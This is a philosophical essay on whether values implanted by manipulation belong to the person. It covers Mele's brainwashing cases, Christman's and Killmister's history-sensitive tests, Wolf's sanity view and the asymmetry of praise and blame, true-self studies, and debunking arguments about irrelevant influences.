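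If Sally is torn, the verdict depends on how much alienation disqualifies a value. Quante objects that Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. If any alienation disqualifies a value, the test is nearly as demanding as the wholeheartedness Christman rejects. If only extreme alienation does, the kind that leaves a person unable to present a settled view of herself to others, the test is too easy to pass. Quante also points out that condemning one of your own traits is an exercise of autonomy. That seems right, but Christman can accept it, because Sally may be governing herself when she rejects the wish to kill George even though the wish isn't part of how she governs herself.

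### When the manipulators supply the standards

The main objection to Christman is that a person's response to her history depends on her standards, and manipulators can implant those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as a general problem for accounts based on reflection, since oppression or manipulation can distort a person's judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. How serious the objection is depends on how much of the person's psychology the manipulators replace.

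Suppose first that the dean's brainwashers give Beth a love of long hours and leave everything else alone, including her friendships and her dislike of being managed. She can then compare the new value with her others. She might find that she can't sit down at her desk without feeling that the dean put her there. Or she might decide that the work is worth doing and that the dean was right about philosophy, though he had no business interfering. The test distinguishes these two responses, and the results seem right. Killmister defends Christman on similar grounds. If Meredith has absorbed only certain norms about women's bodies, she can check them against her other beliefs and commitments, and if they fit, they have plausibly become her own.

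Suppose the psychologists replace everything Sally cares about except her views about influence, so she still believes nobody should alter another person's mind without asking. She can condemn what they did. But Christman is asking about her attitude to the value, and disapproving of the process isn't enough, as the strict upbringing shows. She would also need to think that values acquired in this way don't deserve her allegiance, and that would give her the same reason to disown every value they implanted. If they had also given her a love of opera, she would have to disown that along with the wish to kill George. Christman wants people to reflect on their traits one at a time, so that nobody has to step outside her whole self, but this doesn't help much when all the traits arrived on the same night. The test can still distinguish people who mind such tampering from people who don't, but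 not the murderous value from the harmless one.

The requirement of an acceptable life story doesn't help much here. Sally remembers working for years to become kind, and the wish to kill George fits badly with that. But people often tell stories of conversion. She could say that she was sentimental until some psychologists cured her, and whether she finds that story acceptable depends on her standards.

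Finally, suppose that the psychologists also replace Sally's standards for judging influences, so that she now thinks a night of brainwashing is as good a way as any to acquire values. She reads the whole file and approves. The same treatment would let anyone pass the test with any values the psychologists chose. They could also make someone fail it wrongly. If they left a woman's hard-won kindness alone but made her despise anything people achieve by effort, she would disown a value that nobody had implanted.

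Weimer thinks the later test will have trouble even with Mele's original pair, because a person's present psychology determines how she would respond, and Ann and the brainwashed Beth have the same relevant psychology. This seems too quick, because only Beth has a history of brainwashing to react to. If both women would disown any value that someone had secretly installed in them, Ann's love of philosophy passes the test and Beth's fails. Weimer's point holds if neither would mind, since both values then pass despite their different histories.

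Robert Young suggested in 1980 that a desire is autonomous if we still identify with it after learning what produced it. Christman already saw the problem with this in *Autonomy and Personal History*, where he answered that conditioning could be strong enough to make someone identify with a desire even after she knew its source. Both versions of his account address this by requiring that the person's reflection not be distorted. In the later version, he excludes anything that guarantees a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, torture, or an education that leaves little room for raising questions.

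This is hard to apply to the Sally who approves of everything. If any standards that guarantee approval count as distorting, then a devoted father's do too, since no ordinary account of how he came to love his children would make him reject that love. If standards count as distorting only when someone implanted them by bypassing the person's judgment, Christman gets the right result for Sally. But then the bypassing explains why the value isn't hers, as it does for Mele, and her response explains very little. Quante makes a similar complaint about cases in which people fail to feel alienated when they should. Killmister adds that Christman lists manipulation among the distorting factors without explaining what counts as manipulation.

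Killmister would accept the result for a person whose beliefs and values all come from indoctrination. Killmister argues that they now make up who she is, and that to deny this we would have to suppose she has a hidden true self, untouched by society. This is a good answer for someone whose indoctrination began in infancy. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, similarly argues that a robot could be autonomous even if its makers implanted all its values, because no agent existed until they switched it on. But until the night before, Sally had an adult character, formed in society like everyone else's, so one can object on behalf of that earlier Sally without believing in a hidden self.

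### Asking the earlier person

Killmister's own repair requires a person to positively endorse a value, and her endorsement must survive full knowledge of the value's history and the relevant facts about the world. Killmister's example is hypnosis that makes people approve of hypnosis. The victim would learn what the hypnotist wanted and how people have used hypnosis to reshape others' desires, which would give her access to reasons not to endorse her approval of hypnosis. The repair works if she approves out of ignorance. But the Sally who approves of everything has already read the psychologists' notes. She has no standard by which the facts in them count against the value, and more facts won't necessarily give her one.

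It seems better to judge the change by the standards Sally had before the psychologists arrived. She would have been horrified by what they planned, and Beth was confident that long days in the office would ruin her life. These earlier standards give a clear answer however much the manipulators replaced. The 1991 test shares this advantage, because whether Sally would have resisted as the change began depends on her earlier standards. The advantage is smaller when the change is slow. If manipulators work over ten years, the person's standards shift along the way, and by the fifth year she may no longer want to resist.

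But earlier standards shouldn't have a permanent veto over later values. A young bigot might have resisted the friendships that eventually changed his mind, and his later tolerance is surely his own. Beth's earlier self would still object even after ten years of happy and thoughtful work. Sometimes it also matters whether a person actually used her standards, not just what they would have implied. Copp describes Mr. Lonely, an unhappy man who joins a religious cult and takes on its values. In one version, he foresees the change and allows it because he values friendship and belonging. Copp thinks this need not compromise his autonomy at all. In another, nobody means to manipulate him, but he doesn't notice what is happening, and Copp thinks he is less than fully autonomous during the process. His original values might have favored joining in both versions, but he used them to decide only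 in the first.

So the earlier standards are good evidence that a change was imposed on someone, but they don't show that she can never make the new value her own. They also don't settle whether anyone may restore her earlier values.

### Emotional dependence

The test can give the wrong result even if nobody has altered the person's standards. Pérez de Calleja (2019), in *Autonomy and Indoctrination*, discusses young people whom the Islamic State recruited. They reason about the group's doctrines and endorse them on reflection, so the recruiters haven't bypassed their reasoning as the psychologists bypassed Sally's. Pérez de Calleja argues that the recruits still don't govern themselves, even when they adopt the first of these doctrines, because their emotional needs limit the conclusions they can reach.

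Suppose someone explains the recruiters' methods to one of these young people. If he depends on the group for nearly all his affection and company, he may be unable to conclude that the recruiters took advantage of him, although he would see it at once if another organization did the same to his brother. Copp's Mr. Lonely could be in the same position, since he would be devastated to feel that he no longer belonged.

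Christman could add emotional dependence to his list of distorting factors. But it would be hard to say which kinds belong there, since most people's deepest commitments involve others they can hardly imagine losing. Pérez de Calleja doesn't think autonomy requires emotional independence, and she only tentatively sketches the condition she thinks is missing. Comparing the recruit's verdict on his own case with his verdict on his brother's would at least help reveal the problem. It wouldn't help with the version of Sally who approves of everything, because she would be just as happy for the psychologists to do the same to someone else.

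### Presuming ownership until someone challenges it

Quante thinks philosophers should stop looking for a complete list of conditions. He proposes that we presume people are autonomous and examine a case only when someone has sufficient reason for doubt. People then don't have to trace their values to their sources, which hardly anyone can do. This approach also explains why the psychologists' file matters so much. It is evidence that a team of psychologists copied Sally's values from a killer, which is an excellent reason to doubt those values, whereas the general fact that our parents influenced us is no reason to doubt any particular value.

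Presuming that people's values are their own is a sensible way to treat them, but it doesn't tell us what makes a value someone's own. Before anyone found the file, Sally's neighbors would have been right to presume that her values were hers, though the psychologists had already implanted them. Once somebody challenges the presumption, we also need to know what would answer the challenge. Sally's approval of her values can't answer it if the psychologists produced that approval. Beth can offer better evidence, such as her long-standing interest in philosophy, which predates the dean's concern with her working hours.

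### Resenting the dean and keeping the work

Even an undistorted response to learning the history can be hard to interpret, because anger at the manipulator is easily mistaken for rejection of the value. Resenting a person for what he did is different from feeling alienated from a part of oneself. The piano pupil can resent his teacher every time he sits down to play and still love playing. Natalie may want to be rid of the values she got from the storm, even though she has nobody to resent.

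Resentment may bear more directly on blame. In *Responsibility, Manipulation, and Resentment*, Alm (2015) argues that if someone has reason to resent being manipulated into an action, that is enough to show they aren't responsible for it. Alm, a compatibilist, uses this to explain why manipulated people aren't responsible in the standard cases. He also suggests a way to extend the explanation to manipulation that seems to give no cause for resentment.

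Alm's condition has one advantage over Christman's test: it depends on whether the victim has reason to resent the manipulation, not on whether she does resent it. The Sally who approves of everything feels no resentment, but most of us would say she has plenty of reason to, so her implanted gratitude needn't affect the verdict.

The condition may excuse too many people, though. Carl has good reason to resent the subliminal messages that make him want snacks, but Mele doubts that they affect his responsibility for eating one. Alm could reply that the messages don't manipulate Carl into eating, because they give him only a medium-strength urge, which he usually resists. But Alm would then have to say how strong an influence must be to count as manipulation, and who is excused would depend partly on that strength rather than on resentment alone.

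Suppose Alm is right that Beth deserves no credit for staying late with the manuscript on the first evening, because she has reason to resent what the dean did. Her love of the work could still be her own, and on Christman's later test it may well be. The implications of Alm's argument are less clear once Beth knows about the dean. If she finds out on Tuesday, thinks it over and stays late again on Wednesday, she has as much reason to resent him as before. But he may no longer be manipulating her into staying, because she has decided to carry on knowing what he did. In that case, she could deserve credit for Wednesday's work and still be entitled to demand his resignation.

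## The view that good implanted values differ from bad ones

Frankfurt, Mele and Christman disagree about Sally, but each would judge someone whom psychologists had made kind by the same test he applies to her. Susan Wolf, a compatibilist who developed her account in the 1980s, thinks it also matters whether the values are good. On her account, a person may be responsible for acting on her values, wherever they came from, if she can see what is truly worth doing, but she may not be if those values keep her from seeing it.

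### The dictator's son

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) introduces JoJo, the favorite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo spends his childhood watching his father at work and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, to death or to torture chambers on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

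JoJo meets both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions. Their accounts share what Wolf calls the deep self view, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if her will governs it and her deep self (her highest-order desires or considered values) governs her will. Yet Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

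Wolf concludes that JoJo lacks sanity, not some further kind of control. He didn't choose his deep self, but Wolf, like Frankfurt, thinks that nobody does. She takes the idea of sanity from the M'Naghten Rule, a legal test on which a defendant is sane if he knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. In her broader sense, a sane person has at least a minimal ability to recognize the world for what it is, including what is right and wrong. She thinks responsibility requires a sane deep self, though the person need not have made it sane.

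Wolf's view produces what Sider, in *Wolf on Freedom*, calls an asymmetry between good and bad brainwashing. On her view, JoJo's upbringing took away his freedom, while an ordinary upbringing doesn't, solely because the values he learned were morally wrong. But Wolf isn't a historical theorist in Mele's sense. As Talbert points out, JoJo's past matters to her only indirectly, because it left him unable to respond to moral reasons. She would presumably also excuse him if a blow to the head had done the same.

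Wolf relies on readers agreeing that JoJo isn't responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, noticed that their students needed a lot of coaching before they agreed, so they ran a survey. They gave each student one of three stories, with 30 students per story, and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. When JoJo was a dictator with no described past, the average was 5.8. When he grew up at his father's side in a country cut off from the world, it fell to 4.77, but every student still rated him at least somewhat blameworthy. In the third story, he also spent a year abroad at 21 and saw leaders who respected their people. The average was 4.93, which was not significantly different from 4.77.

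Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that Wolf hasn't shown a need for the sanity condition. JoJo doesn't know that cruelty is wrong, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't learn it. Wolf could reply that the year abroad made no difference to the ratings, as one would expect if people thought JoJo couldn't learn from it. Faraci and Shoemaker answer that ignorance this deep might remain after a year abroad even if JoJo could still overcome it, and admit that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

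They also suggest that the harder it would be for JoJo to see that he is wrong, the less people blame him. This seems right, but it is closer to Wolf's view than they allow, because it makes blame depend on how able JoJo is to recognize moral reasons.

### Why praise might require less than blame

In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf says that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, explains that this position lies between two others. She thinks the deep self view requires too little, because JoJo satisfies it. Wolf thinks the other view requires too much, because people would have to be able to rise above all their existing values and act against reason as well as with it. She can't see why anyone would want the ability to act against reason. A swimmer who sees a drowning child and rescues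 her wouldn't be freer in any worthwhile sense if he could also have let her drown.

So someone who acts badly is responsible only if she could have done better, while someone who acts well for good reasons needn't have been able to do worse. Dana Nelkin defends the same asymmetry in *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011). Rosell (2014), in a review of that book, sets out her main argument, which runs as follows:

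1. If a person is blameworthy for an action, she ought not to have done it.
2. If she ought not to have done it, she could have refrained.
3. So she is blameworthy only if she could have refrained.

The second step relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Applied to a good action, the principle implies only that the person could do what she ought to do, and she evidently could, since she did it.

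Nelkin also considers an argument from fairness. Blame can harm people, so it seems only fair that they have had a chance to avoid it, whereas nobody complains of having had no chance to avoid acting well. Rosell objects that an undeserved A is as unfair as an undeserved F. He asks why luck in our abilities should undermine blame if it doesn't undermine praise. This is a good objection to the argument from fairness, which Nelkin herself has doubts about, but it doesn't affect the argument from "ought".

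However, the argument from "ought" shows only that one reason for requiring alternatives doesn't apply to praise, and there may be other reasons that do. An ancient author said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid replied that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. Russell quotes Reid's reply as a contrast to Wolf. He also quotes Watson's 2013 remark that, as far as Watson knew, only Wolf and Nelkin accepted the asymmetry. Mayr has since defended a restricted version of it in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry* (2019).

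For Wolf, a person could have done better if she had the necessary capacities and nothing prevented her from using them. Her example is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose can see that she should be grading, and nothing stops her. Wolf thinks Rose could be able to grade even if physical laws determined every movement of her body, but not if her psychology determined that she would do the wrong thing. R. Jay Wallace asks why a physical impossibility shouldn't count as preventing her too. Sally's case avoids that dispute because her obstacle is psychological. In One Bad Day, her new values rule out mercy, so Wolf can excuse her as she excuses JoJo.

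### One Good Day

Mele's reverse case, One Good Day, distinguishes Wolf's explanation of Sally's innocence from his own. While Chuck sleeps, the psychologists erase his values and give him Sally's. He wakes up kind and spends the day doing charitable things that he would have found unthinkable the day before.

If Wolf and Nelkin are right, it doesn't matter that Chuck can no longer be cruel, because he sees that people need help and helps them for that reason. De Marco and Cyr report that Nelkin and Ann Whittle both consider him praiseworthy. But many people give him no credit, just as they don't blame Sally, and defenders of the asymmetry can't explain that judgment.

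Wenzel shares Mele's view that Chuck deserves no credit. Mele's four conditions don't depend on whether the new values are good, and Chuck meets them as clearly as Sally does. In *Moral Responsibility and History Revisited* (2009), Mele prefers to talk about moral credit because "praise" sounds too lofty for many good deeds. So he means that Chuck deserves no credit at all, not merely that his kindness falls short of something admirable.

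Mele describes a similar pair of cases. Art has worked for years to become generous, and can no longer bring himself to refuse a homeless child who asks for help. Bart was a self-made "selfish jerk" who enjoyed humiliating homeless people until last night, when someone replaced his values with Art's. This morning, each of them helps a child.

It does seem wrong to give Art and Bart the same credit overall, but Wolf and Nelkin can give Art more, because he can also deserve credit for the years he spent becoming generous. Michael McKenna similarly argues that manipulated people may be just as responsible as anyone else for what they do afterwards, but are responsible for fewer things, because they aren't responsible for the characters they act from. This explains much of the difference between Art and Bart, but it won't satisfy Mele, who thinks Bart deserves no credit even for what he did this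 morning.

Mele also imagines that, instead of new values, Chuck receives a vivid one-day vision of Plato's Form of the Good (roughly, goodness itself) and does the same good deeds because of it. Mele says he might be able to judge this case if someone explained the magic to him, but insists that showing a person the Good is very different from implanting values in him. Wolf's defenders would have to say that the psychologists did something like both. If the psychologists had only given Chuck an urge to carry people's shopping, he wouldn't be acting for the right reasons. But they gave him everything Sally valued, presumably including her sense of why other people matter. He now notices when someone is in trouble and understands why that is a reason to help. It's hard to deny him all credit for that, even though no such reason led him to become this way.

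### Telling Chuck and Sally

Suppose that the psychologists leave Chuck as he is, and that the next morning he learns what they did. Wolf's and Nelkin's accounts concern responsibility, but both assume that there are right reasons for a person to see, which suggests that Chuck may keep his kindness because it is good. The people he was planning to help still need help, whatever the psychologists did. By the same reasoning, Sally should get rid of her cruelty because it is bad, as it would be if she had acquired it in childhood.

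The advice leaves open whether either value is the person's own. Wolf herself allows that JoJo's cruelty expresses what he deeply values.

Even if the advice is correct, it may not help Sally, who needs it most. In the milder version of her story, she can still see moral reasons faintly, so Wolf could blame her, at least a little, if she read the file and killed George anyway. But the psychologists altered the standards she would judge by, which is the same problem that Christman's test faced. If someone told her to keep whatever was good, she might well keep the cruelty, as confidently as Chuck would keep his kindness.

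The advice helps Beth even less. Her old life of many interests was good, and so is a life devoted to philosophy. She may keep her new enthusiasm because philosophy is worth doing, but so was everything the brainwashers removed. If she has lost something by the exchange, it isn't because she now cares about something worthless.

### Value that doesn't depend on the valuer

The advice to Sally assumes that cruelty is bad whatever she thinks of it. Faraci and Shoemaker object that Wolf's account is too strongly realist, because it treats moral facts as part of the world and holds that sane people can recognize them much as they recognize physical objects. People who think there are no moral facts will reject this view, as will contractualists, who hold that moral facts depend on what reasonable people would agree to.

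Contractualists can probably still give Sally the same advice. If reasonable people would agree to forbid murder, then killing George is wrong even if Sally approves of it. The advice requires only that the standard be independent of Sally's attitudes, not of everyone's.

This view isn't available to people who think that what is worth doing for a person depends on what she most deeply cares about. For them, the psychologists replaced Sally's reasons when they replaced her values. Nothing she now cares about makes George's life matter to her, so on their account she isn't failing to see that it matters. They can still say that the rest of us have every reason to stop her, or that the psychologists wronged her. They might also find a reason for her to change in some value that the psychologists left in place. But they can't tell her to give up the cruelty simply because it is bad.

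### The good true self

Wolf's view may appeal to people partly because of how they think about the self. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, asked observers whether behaviors reflected a person's true self. In their first study, observers were more likely to say so when they considered the behavior morally good than when they considered it bad. A second study found the same pattern and showed that answers depended on observers' own moral values.

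Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected the data. FORRT's entry on *Value Judgments and the True Self*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful. When participants had to choose between answers, the first study's effect was about half its original size (a partial eta squared of 0.20 instead of 0.39) but still substantial. Participants also rated how far each change reflected the person's true self. According to the replication team's reply to reviewers, the average was 68.4 for morally good changes and 54.9 for bad ones, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Morally neutral changes scored lower than either.

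De Freitas, Sarkissian, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found this pattern in all four cultures they tested. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) describe a related experiment by Kevin Tobia, in which adults thought that fictional characters' identities would change more if the characters changed for the worse than if they changed for the better. People who think this way will probably feel that Sally has lost herself and Chuck has found himself, even though the psychologists manipulated both in the same way.

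These results don't clearly support Wolf's view. If two observers disagree about which of a man's lives is better, each will tend to see his true self in the life she prefers, and they can't both be right. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* (2017) quotes the psychologist Nina Strohminger, who concludes that what counts as part of the true self is subjective and depends on what each person most values. So when we feel that Chuck's kindness is more truly his than Sally's cruelty is hers, we may just be expressing our approval of kindness.

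Wolf's defenders can reasonably reply that goodness might affect whether a value is someone's own, even if people apply this idea according to their own, sometimes mistaken, views of what is good. In the same way, two people who disagree about which witnesses are honest will also disagree about which ones to believe, but honesty still matters to whether we should believe them. The studies can't rule out the defenders' view, but they explain why we would find it attractive even if it were false, so its appeal isn't much evidence that it's true.

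The studies also fit Wolf's claims only loosely, because their questions were about the true self, while Wolf and Nelkin write about who deserves praise and blame. Someone could think that JoJo's cruelty hides a better self and still blame him for it, as most of Faraci and Shoemaker's students did to some degree. The results also don't show what people would say about a change that psychologists had secretly produced. When we hear that a neglectful father has become a devoted one, we normally assume that he had some reason to change. Mele and Wenzel know that Chuck had none, and they give him no credit even though they presumably approve of kindness as much as anyone.

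The same tendency could affect how Sally sees her own values, if people judge themselves as they judge others. Since she now approves of cruelty, she would be inclined to see the change as her true self emerging at last. She thought more or less this when she woke up, and she could go on thinking it after reading the file.

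## Whether learning of the implantation is a reason to give up the value

Beth has found out what the dean did, and she has to decide whether to go on caring about long hours. It isn't obvious how the news could help her. David Hume held that desires don't represent anything, so they can't be true or false, and reason can criticize a desire only by criticizing a belief that goes with it. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of wanting to wear a garlic necklace because of an irrational belief in vampires. Beth seems to have no belief like that for the news to correct. If she wants to do philosophy for its own sake, learning what the dean did doesn't show her that philosophy is a worse means to anything.

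Hubin, who thinks Hume was largely right, also explains why a desire need not still depend on what caused it. Suppose someone has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a faucet that she now wants to turn on faucets for no further reason. Thirst produced this desire but no longer supports it, so she could easily keep the desire after learning that the water is off.

The news might still lead Beth to give up her end in three ways. Her devotion may rest on a belief that long days of philosophy are worthwhile, and the news may remove the support for that belief. She may have a separate aim of not letting other people decide what she cares about. Or the news may simply make her lose the desire, as a song can lose its charm once you find out who wrote it.

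### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Some desires don't rest on a belief that their object is good. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995) describes a man whom a psychologist kidnapped and conditioned to feel a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees a necktie. It also describes a woman in a culture where mourners wear ties and people greet them respectfully by barking. If she learns that the custom has changed, she has a reason to stop wanting to bark. The man's urge doesn't rest on any such belief. Beth not only wants to read manuscripts but also thinks the work is worth doing, so we can ask what happens to that belief when she learns where it came from.

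The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar question about his own education. As Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences*, Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers his age who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements whose truth also depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since that is no reason to think it sound.

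It is natural to think that someone who learns his value was implanted should become less confident in it. As Schechter puts it in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, a belief with an irrelevant cause doesn't solely reflect the evidence. But all our beliefs have some irrelevant causes, and we can't give up every belief. Vavova tries to separate the harmful causes from the harmless ones.

Ronald Dworkin thought that if you have good reasons for a belief, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to it. Vavova replies that if you learn that someone hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not a fact about Maine. Roger White suggested that the real problem in cases like Cohen's is disagreement with other intelligent people. But a belief would still be suspect if a dictator had brainwashed everyone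 into sharing it.

In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment in which some data convince you that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then email you to say that they used subliminal cues in a video to prime half the participants to read the data that way. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by saying that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky. According to Vavova, you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and your arguments for it, to think you are mistaken. Lacking an independent guarantee that you are right isn't enough reason to revise it, because nobody has a guarantee that she isn't a brain in a vat.

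Beth can't defend her devotion by pointing out how absorbing she finds the manuscript, because the brainwashers would have made her find it absorbing whether or not it was worth her time.

### How far Beth's confidence should fall

Suppose that, leaving her new enthusiasm aside, Beth would give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that long days of philosophy are worth what they cost her. Suppose too that her own judgment is fairly reliable: she would feel a strong conviction with probability 0.8 if they are worth it and 0.2 if they aren't. By Bayes' theorem, feeling the conviction should raise her probability to

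(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The table repeats the calculation for other sources of the conviction, starting from 0.5 each time.

| Source of Beth's conviction | Chance of the conviction if the work is worth it | Chance if it isn't | Resulting probability that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own judgment | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Brainwashers who ignore whether an end is worthwhile | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
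| Brainwashers who tend to pick worthwhile ends | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Brainwashers who tend to pick bad ends | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| An even chance of her own judgment or of brainwashers who ignore worth | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the brainwashers would have given her the conviction regardless, it is no evidence either way, and her probability returns to 0.5. The bottom row is her equivalent of the pet therapy email. Her probability there falls to 0.6, more than halfway back to 0.5, because a strong conviction is itself some evidence that her brainwashers always produce one.

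The numbers are invented, but they show that implantation by itself may matter very little. An implanter with good judgment leaves Beth at 0.75, barely below where she started. Parents who want their child to live well probably resemble this implanter, which is one reason that learning you got a value from your parents needn't alarm you. The dean is a harder case. He can presumably recognize good philosophy, but nothing in the story suggests that he asked whether Beth's other interests were worth keeping.

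The calculation does not depend on consent. A storm that happened to give Beth the same conviction would leave her at 0.5, while a ruthless manipulator with excellent judgment would leave her at 0.75. This argument is therefore separate from the question of ownership. How the brainwashers treated Beth matters here only if it is evidence of how they chose what to implant.

A fall to 0.5 also doesn't mean Beth has discovered that the work is worthless. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes what we have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational to do, which depends on our beliefs. If you wrongly believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, but you have no reason to. On Parfit's view, our reasons for having an aim are the facts that make it worth achieving, and the dean's scheme isn't one of those facts. Learning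 of the scheme gives Beth a reason to doubt that philosophy deserves so much of her time, but if philosophy does deserve it, she had good reason to care about it all along.

When her credence is 0.5, what she should do depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Beth can keep working long hours for a term and ask friends, whose judgment the brainwashers didn't alter, whether her life seems better for it. Sally couldn't undo killing George, and if there is an even chance that his life matters as much as she used to think, she has a very strong reason to leave him alone.

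### When all the person's values are new

These calculations need a starting probability. Beth can arrive at one because she was already a philosopher and still has some of her old standards. But if the psychologists replaced all of Sally's values with Chuck's, those values already influence her estimate of how likely it is that killing George is worthwhile. Asked to set her conviction aside, she might sincerely say 0.95. After reading the file, she would no longer count her conviction as evidence, but her estimate would still be 0.95.

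Requiring her to start from a probability of 0.5 because she can't trust her values isn't neutral either. Almost anyone else would think 0.5 is an absurdly high probability that killing an unpleasant neighbor would be worthwhile.

Vavova considers a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the distinction he learned to accept at Oxford. To assess his belief in that distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, which would leave him nothing to assess it with, so Vavova's principle doesn't require him to revise it. If Sally were in the same position, she wouldn't have to doubt herself, because the psychologists had been so thorough, while Beth, whom the brainwashers changed less, would have to reconsider.

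Sally isn't quite in that position, because the psychologists replaced her values and not her knowledge of the world. She knows that they could have copied someone else, and that the day before she was just as sure of the opposite. Vavova thinks the real Cohen probably should lose confidence, because he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, and their graduates couldn't all be right. Sally could reason similarly about her two sets of values if she can compare them by something other than the values themselves. She might notice that one set came from years of dealing with people and the other from a single night of intervention by the psychologists. But that helps only if she still thinks dealing with people teaches you something about what matters.

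Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, would allow her more confidence. Elga argues that an irrelevant influence should worry you only if it put you at risk of violating your own standards for reasoning. Elga's example is a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing, so she should doubt the calculation, even if it is correct. Graduate school could have a similar effect if it made students accept their professors' arguments too easily. But suppose that Oxford and Harvard instill different standards and that their students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks that an Oxford student who learns this has no special reason for doubt. The discovery is unsettling only because it reminds her that even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs could be unjustified,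 which is a worry everyone faces.

Elga argues that it is sometimes reasonable to stand by a judgment while believing that a coin toss determined it, and to conclude that one got lucky. He imagines parents who tossed a coin over their infant twins. One twin got an injection that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive, and the other got one with the opposite effect. Years later, the parents show their believing daughter a video of the coin toss and the injection. If it were never reasonable to stand by such a judgment, Elga argues, no reasonable person could ever find out that a coin toss had determined how she judges things, which is absurd.

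This overlooks the possibility that the daughter could believe the video and suspend judgment about God, in which case the toss would explain only what she used to think. Elga supposes that the treatment also affects her judgments after she learns about it, so perhaps she is unable to suspend judgment, but that would show only that she can't give up her belief.

If the brainwashers made Beth overrate manuscripts by standards she has always had, she is like the pilot, and both Elga and Vavova would tell her to be less confident. Sally, however, received new standards and may be applying them correctly. Elga's argument would then let her say that she was lucky the psychologists chose Chuck. But she would have said the same about any other donor, so this closely resembles the reassurance that Vavova won't allow the person in the pet therapy experiment. Vavova's answer seems better as long as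 Sally has something left to check her values against. If she has nothing left, it is hard to see what either could say to change her mind.

### If valuing something makes it valuable

So far, Beth's conviction has counted as evidence of whether her work is worthwhile. That makes sense if the work can be worthwhile or not regardless of what she thinks of it. Parfit calls theories that take this view value-based. He rejects desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from our desires or aims, and objects that they can't account for reasons to have those aims in the first place.

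On the simplest desire-based view, philosophy is worthwhile for Beth because she values it, so her conviction isn't evidence of some separate fact about its worth to her. Given that she values it, the probability that it is worthwhile for her is 1, whoever caused her to value it. Since there is no separate fact for her to get wrong, learning where the value came from can't show that she was mistaken.

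Sharon Street argues for a view of this general kind from the origins of our values. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street notes that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value, such as their own children's welfare. Realists, who think that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, have to explain how this influence relates to the truth about value. If they say it is unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. If they say selection favored ancestors who could see what was really valuable, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks there are better explanations of why those ancestors survived. The first option resembles the case of brainwashers who ignore worth, and the second resembles the case of brainwashers who tend to pick well. Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes,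 which leaves no coincidence to explain.

A realist about value can therefore tell Sally that her values are probably mistaken because the psychologists weren't trying to get them right, which a defender of the simple desire-based view can't. But the realist also has to explain why the same doubt doesn't extend to everyone else's values. One answer is that we know much more about the psychologists than about how evolution affected any particular value, but Street would reply that we know enough about evolution to be worried.

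People who think value depends on attitudes can still say that a person's value is mistaken if it conflicts with other things she cares about more. They can also adopt what Parfit calls a deliberative theory, on which we have reason to do something if we would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. On either view, the news about the dean matters only because of what else Beth wants or how the news changes her desires.

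### Not wanting to be the dean's creation

If Beth strongly wants other people not to decide what she cares about, even Hume could accept that she has a reason to give up her implanted devotion to long hours. Hubin describes a modern version of Hume's view on which we can criticize any desire for interfering with other desires. For example, wanting to watch the late show every night might be irrational if it stopped you from achieving things that matter more to you. This criticism concerns the effects of having the desire, not what the desire is for, so it could apply equally to an implanted love of kindness.

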